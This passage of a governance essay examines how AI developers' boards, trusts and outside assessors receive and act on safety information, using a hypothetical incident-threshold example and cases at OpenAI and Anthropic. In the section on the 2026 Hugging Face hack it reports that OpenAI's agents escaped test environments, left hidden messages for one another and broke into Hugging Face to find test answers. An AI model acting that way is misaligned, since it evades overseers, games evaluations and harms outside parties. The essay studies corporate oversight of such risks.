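Auditors check uncertain estimates, such as how many of a bank's loans will go unpaid, by examining the bank's method, data and assumptions. An assessor could similarly state whether an AI company followed its published method for rating risk and whether its evidence supports the rating. METR gave this sort of expert opinion when it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

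Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from auditing in other industries and proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, then report publicly. Specific claims suit assurance well because they can turn out to be false, but the developer chooses which claims to make. Accounting rules require a company to report its debts along with its sales, but no comparable rules govern a benefit report. An auditor could confirm every figure in Brightwater's 120-word statement without noticing that it left out the hospital attack. Assurance would be more useful if it also covered completeness, for example by confirming that the report lists every incident above a stated severity.

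### Certifying a whole company

B Lab's certificate covers a company as a whole, not particular claims. Customers need only look for the logo, but it can hide a great deal. Under B Lab's old points system, which set no minimum in any category, an AI developer might have passed because of its good pay, charitable giving and unusual board, without having to show that its models were safe. In 2025 B Lab published new standards that replace the points total with minimum requirements on each topic, so a company can no longer make up for failing one topic by doing well on another. But topics such as fair work and climate action mostly concern how a company treats its staff and surroundings, and barely cover what a frontier model might do.

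Unlike the embedded assessors, B Lab can refuse to renew a company's certificate, as happened to the bicycle-parts maker Chris King, and the public can see that the company no longer has one. OpenAI, by contrast, could let a pilot expire and call it complete. A certificate for developers might cover only how a company treats its assessors, not whether the company is safe: whether it gave them the access they asked for, let them publish unfavourable findings and kept them on for the agreed term. A developer that shut its assessors out would then lose the certificate, even if nobody could prove that its models were dangerous.

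## How boards use the measurements

Outside checks can establish that a figure is true, but the figure will change what a company does only if people with power over the company, usually its directors, see it and act on it. Most directors have other jobs, meet a few times a year and learn about the company from the executives they are supposed to supervise. A board that wants to use safety measurements therefore has to decide in advance which ones it must see, how quickly, and what will happen when one gets worse.

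### From an indicator to a decision

Suppose Brightwater's agents carry out 25 million tasks a quarter. The board tracks serious incidents, which it defines as cases where an agent damages or enters a computer system without permission. Normally about five occur each quarter, or 0.2 per million tasks. In the third quarter the incident team records eleven, or 0.44 per million.

In January, before anyone knew these figures, the board set a threshold of 0.3 per million. At the current volume, eight incidents in a quarter are enough to exceed it, and the board's safety committee must then hold a review. Any threshold will sometimes give the wrong answer, because the number of incidents varies by chance. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events, gives these probabilities:

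| Incidents that trigger a review | Chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 0.2 | Chance of a review if the rate has doubled to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 38% | 93% |
| 8 or more | 13% | 78% |
| 11 or more | 1.4% | 42% |

A needless review takes an afternoon of the directors' time, while a missed doubling could do far more harm to customers, so eight is a better trigger than eleven. With a trigger of six, the committee would meet for no reason in more than a third of quarters and might stop taking the alarm seriously. Some incidents, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's computers, should reach the committee whatever the total is.

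Bad news can easily get lost before it reaches the board. Brightwater plans to launch a new version of its agent next month, so the chief executive would rather avoid a review. A monitor that was not running in earlier quarters found three of the eleven incidents. Someone could exclude those three to make the comparison fair, which leaves eight. If a manager then regrades one of the eight from "serious" to "moderate", the rate falls to 0.28 and no review takes place, even though each adjustment is defensible on its own. Brightwater's incident team therefore sends the original count to the committee's chair and the chief executive at the same time, and lists any adjustments separately.

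The committee meets within a week and questions both the engineers who investigated the incidents and their managers. It learns that seven of the eleven incidents involved a feature that lets agents work overnight without asking for approval. It decides to switch the feature off and postpone the launch by six weeks, which management expects to cost $40 million in sales. The minutes record the figures, the cost, the rejected alternatives and one director's vote against.

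The minutes also name the engineer responsible for the repair and a date for checking the result. If the rate were still 0.44, the chance of five or fewer incidents in another 25 million tasks would be only about 4%, so a count that low would be good evidence of improvement. In its next benefit report, Brightwater publishes the rate for every quarter, the threshold, the decision and its cost. Section 366 does not require these disclosures, but they would show readers how the directors balance profit against the company's purpose.

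OpenAI has a similar chain for decisions about safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects them, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Management therefore stands between the experts and the directors. OpenAI could reduce the risk in this arrangement by sending the committee every recommendation that management rejects, with the reasons.

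### Internal audit and protected channels

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They can do this properly only if the people they check cannot fire them, so they should report to a committee of the board. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it.

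At Brightwater, the auditors would regrade a sample of the incidents that managers had marked as moderate, because any missing serious incident would probably be among them. They could also test the whole reporting route by having a colleague report an invented incident and timing how long it takes to reach the committee's chair.

Staff may know about dangers that no indicator covers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to share employees' anonymous concerns about catastrophic risk with directors every quarter. An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to a process for anonymous reports and a Responsible Scaling Officer to help carry out the policy. Such an officer is useful for most concerns, but a concern about the chief executive should go straight to the board.

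OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the safety employees who wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, shows how fragile these channels can be. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Balesni, like Korbak, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to the hack or to their contact with METR. Korbak says OpenAI did give Korbak's communication with METR as the reason, but only orally. Wang says OpenAI cited Wang's access to an executive's email. OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting, and Wang says its IT staff never acted on a request to remove it.

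Neither outsiders nor most of OpenAI's staff can tell who is right. Employees deciding whether to raise a concern know only that colleagues who worked on a sensitive investigation lost their jobs. OpenAI could limit the damage by requiring the Safety and Security Committee to hear from anyone involved in a safety investigation before the company dismisses them. This would delay a justified dismissal by a few days.

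### Budgets and pay

A board can also use its control over budgets. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and people familiar with the team told reporters that the team never received that share. A board could easily monitor such a promise if the finance department reported every quarter how much computing power the team had requested and received.

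Some companies tie executives' pay to safety. Microsoft made security a factor in its executives' bonuses after Chinese hackers used a flaw in its systems to read American officials' email in 2023. The board also cut chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus for the 2024 financial year, at his request, from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose to about $79 million because most of it was in stock. Boeing based 60% of the annual bonus score in its commercial aircraft division on safety and quality after a panel blew off one of its aircraft in flight in January 2024.

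The drilling company Transocean shows how badly such a scheme can go wrong. In April 2010, an explosion on its Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees. The following year, the company told stockholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety and paid its executives safety bonuses. The claim was accurate by the company's measures, which were the rate of incidents across all its operations and a score for their potential severity. After a public outcry, the executives gave the bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

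An AI company that paid bonuses on its average incident rate could make the same mistake. It could cancel the safety bonus after any catastrophe, but managers would then have a reason to hide one. A better scheme would hold the bonus back for several years and reward managers for reporting problems quickly, so that managers who concealed an incident would risk losing more than those who reported it.

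Safety bonuses probably matter least to top executives. An executive with $1 billion of company stock gains $10 million when the share price rises by 1%, which would outweigh almost any safety bonus. Bonuses could matter more to the managers who decide whether to interrupt a test, since most of them have far less stock and may fear that a delay will hurt their careers.

### What every Delaware board already owes

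Directors of ordinary Delaware corporations already have a legal duty to stay informed about serious risks. The duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigators accused it of paying doctors for referrals. In a 1996 case, stockholders argued that the directors should have prevented this. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement, but wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for alerting them to such problems.

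Delaware's supreme court adopted a version of this rule in 2006. Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its warnings.

The court applied the first part of the rule in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker in Texas, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated reports of the bacteria in the company's plants, but the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. The board had no committee for the subject and no rule about when managers had to inform it. The court allowed the suit to proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Following the regulator's rules in the factories was not enough if the board had no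 system for hearing about problems.

A similar suit followed the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people. A Delaware judge let it go ahead in 2021, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. Model safety is surely as central to a frontier AI developer as aircraft safety is to Boeing, so a developer's board that never discussed it would be taking a considerable legal risk.

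Still, the duty is modest, because plaintiffs have to show bad faith. Allen called such claims possibly the hardest in corporate law to win. A board with a safety committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes has usually done enough, even if it makes poor decisions. Delaware's courts have also applied the duty mainly to lawbreaking. In 2022 a judge dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, whose software hackers used to break into American government agencies, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that the company broke the law.

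SB 53 makes this limit less important for AI companies. A developer that ignores its own safety framework breaks the law, so directors who knew about the violation and did nothing could not easily describe it as an ordinary business risk.

In one respect a PBC's directors face more personal risk for failing to monitor the company than for neglecting its public purpose. A failure to monitor, known as a Caremark breach, counts as disloyalty, unlike most failures to balance the three interests, so a charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for it. Shareholders can also sue over it without holding the 2% of shares required for suits over balancing.

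The rule could perversely lead a cautious lawyer to prefer that some bad news stay with management, because directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never receive. But keeping the board uninformed is also risky, since the plaintiffs' best evidence in *Marchand* was the near-absence of food safety from Blue Bell's board minutes.

### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Neither the Caremark rule nor PBC status makes directors put the public ahead of profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust because it did not think PBC status was enough on its own.

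The trust has five trustees and holds a single share with no financial value. Since Anthropic's listing, its seven board seats have worked as follows, according to Ortutay:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | Other stockholders, among whom the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes |
| One | The trust nominates a candidate, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment or removal |

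Anthropic expects its founders to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and that it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The exemption has thus helped the founders limit the trust's power.

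The seventh director has the deciding vote when the other six are evenly divided, for example if the trust's three directors want to replace the chief executive and the other three do not. Because the trust and the committee can each block a candidate, this director will probably be someone both sides find acceptable. That may produce a sensible board in normal times, but the trustees can't count on the seventh vote in a serious dispute.

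Before the listing, the trust had more power on paper than in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) records that in early October the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, but one of the four was vacant, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. The vacancy made an even split possible, and in a split Amodei would have had the deciding vote, even on questions where the trust might have wanted to restrain management.

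The trustees also cannot manage the company. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors' everyday decisions will "have to go through the effort of removing directors", and may not be able to remove a majority. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

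The trust's access to information has improved. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust's right to advance notice of certain important board actions. In April 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy to require regular briefings for the trustees. The change also lets them request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

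As GovAI explains, the trustees must also approve a risk report if Anthropic's decision to proceed depends partly on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger other developers already create. An independent vote is useful here because a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to rely on this argument. But Anthropic can amend the policy, so the trustees should ask for the same rights in the charter.

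Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both before the listing. Narasimhan serves on it while running one of the world's largest drug companies, so the committee will depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff prepare for it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

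OpenAI's committee has more direct power over safety than Anthropic's trust. It belongs to the nonprofit's board, has a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security, and can require precautions, including halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe the PBC's board meetings.

In May 2026, Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony as evidence that the committee can use its powers.

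Kolter also said that the company had not resisted. This may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays management would accept anyway. OpenAI could help readers judge by publishing how long each delay lasted, why it happened and whether management had already planned one.

The committee's main weakness seems to be a lack of staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, though it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's committee can stop the PBC from releasing a model.

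A committee can use the company's own experts, and often should for technical questions. But the people who explain a danger to the directors may then also be responsible for it. Two or three employees working only for the committee could read incident logs, talk to engineers and notice when a briefing left something out.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face hack

The July 2026 hack tested whether information about danger would reach this committee. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to a test. Weeks earlier, they had found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates in this table, and Not For Private Gain adds some details.

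| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI is known to have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first known message for others | Nobody at the time |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff, who advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
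| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | The security team, whose leaders did not know about the messages |
| 7–8 July | Tests resumed, and agents regained internet access | Nobody at the time |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at the time |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own models | The security team |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | The Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review |

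About seven weeks passed between the first internal observation and the alert that exposed the Hugging Face hack. Sabin (2026) concluded in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that with hindsight some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

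The information first got lost among staff far below the board. One team saw the messages in May, other people handled the alert in June, and the leaders of the July response did not know how the messages and the alert were related. OpenAI could have made the June decision much easier with a rule that any escape from a test environment stops the test until someone senior understands what happened. The on-call staff would then not have had to judge the danger themselves, probably with incomplete information and under pressure to let the test finish.

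Much less is public about what information reached the directors. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the hack on 21 July, it wrote that the committee was overseeing its review and receiving regular briefings on new controls. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about any of the earlier escapes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes most of the attack on Hugging Face but none of the warnings in May and June, so the outside investigators could not settle the question either.

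The committee may have heard little, partly because OpenAI seems to have designed its reporting mainly around models that customers would use. OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices* promised the committee regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on monitoring after release. The model mainly responsible for the hack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the committee could have reviewed every launch carefully without learning that it existed.

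OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which dates from the same month as the first warnings, includes a section on safety incidents. Under the company's response plan, staff assess how severe an incident is and notify "appropriate internal teams". The section does not mention the directors. OpenAI has since announced an automated system that should alert its safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident. OpenAI could also require that the committee's chair be told of any unauthorised escape within a day.

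Under such a rule, Kolter would have heard about the problem in late May, though this might not have prevented the hack. One employee later said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so managers might have described the escape as routine. Without staff of its own, the committee would have had little basis to disagree. An assistant who saw the May, June and early July reports together would have had a better chance of noticing the pattern than a team that saw only one.

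After the hack, OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed its most advanced training runs, and accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls. Management may have chosen these measures itself, or the committee may have insisted on them. OpenAI should say which, because only the second would be evidence that the committee can force the company to make large sacrifices.

### Guardians who can overrule investors

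Some scholars doubt that anyone should have this sort of power over investors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Jesse Fried, a Harvard Law School professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue that "mission guardians" can harm both investors and the mission. Gioino (2026) describes their two main cases in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

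When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold investments in Unilever. In 2022, despite the board's decision, Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

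The other case is OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. The directors who had worried most about safety lost their seats, and several safety researchers eventually left to start rival companies. Fried argues that the way the directors acted made OpenAI less safe by their own standards, though he does not claim that they were wrong about Altman.

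These are good reasons for guardians to think about what will happen after they use their power, but weaker reasons for having no guardians. If the OpenAI directors had kept quiet, Altman would still have stayed in charge, and the safety researchers might have left anyway. The nonprofit's control also gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware grounds to negotiate in 2025. Without that control, OpenAI would probably have no Safety and Security Committee with the power to halt a release.

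The sample is also small, with only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Foundations have controlled several large Danish companies for decades, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk. In 2025 Novo Nordisk's foundation forced out much of the company's board after a disagreement over how quickly the board should change. The comparison isn't exact, because the foundation owns more than a quarter of the company and so loses money if its decisions harm the business. The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position, while Anthropic's trust has no financial stake. Guardians with a stake may be more careful with investors' money, but they also have a reason to avoid expensive safety decisions.

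Spectacular failures are easier to find than quiet successes. A guardian that persuades management to wait three weeks for another safety test has done its job, but this will rarely make the news. Hardly anyone would know that OpenAI's committee requested two delays if Musk had not sued the company.

Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because, as he understands it, a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. He calls this a "kill switch" and expects it to keep the trustees moderate. But Gioino's article appeared in June, before Anthropic published the terms of its listing. In October, loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter and supposed it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

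Who holds the power to overrule Anthropic's trust matters as much as whether that power exists. Outside investors could use it against trustees who were reckless with investors' money. If the founders and employees can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz believes, management could also use the power against trustees who were right about a danger. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing the trust agreement.

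### Power without information

A company can fail to stop a danger because the people with the power to act don't know about it, or because those who do know lack that power. The evidence so far suggests that the lack of knowledge tends to come first. OpenAI's committee had the power to require precautions in May 2026, but there is no sign that anyone gave it a reason to do so until after the hack.

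People with information but no formal power can still persuade a manager, use an anonymous channel, or go to a regulator. These routes are slow, and people sometimes lose their jobs for taking them, but directors who haven't heard about a problem can't act on it at all. Information is also usually easier to provide than formal power. OpenAI could give its committee three assistants and access to the incident log within weeks, whereas Anthropic would have to rewrite its charter to give the trust full control of a fourth seat.

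When directors know about a danger but action would be expensive, the main problem is whether they have the power to act. Anthropic's trustees now have a fairly good right to information, but in a serious dispute with the founders they might have only three of the seven votes. The trust has not faced such a dispute in public, so nobody knows whether the seventh director would support the trust.

The OpenAI directors of 2023 had plenty of formal power, but they could not use it successfully without staff support. They accused Altman of not being consistently candid and gave almost no details, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they could not check. A board that halted a release because the model had crossed a published threshold would be in a much better position. Employees and investors might still object, but they would have known the rule beforehand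 and could see the same figures as the directors.
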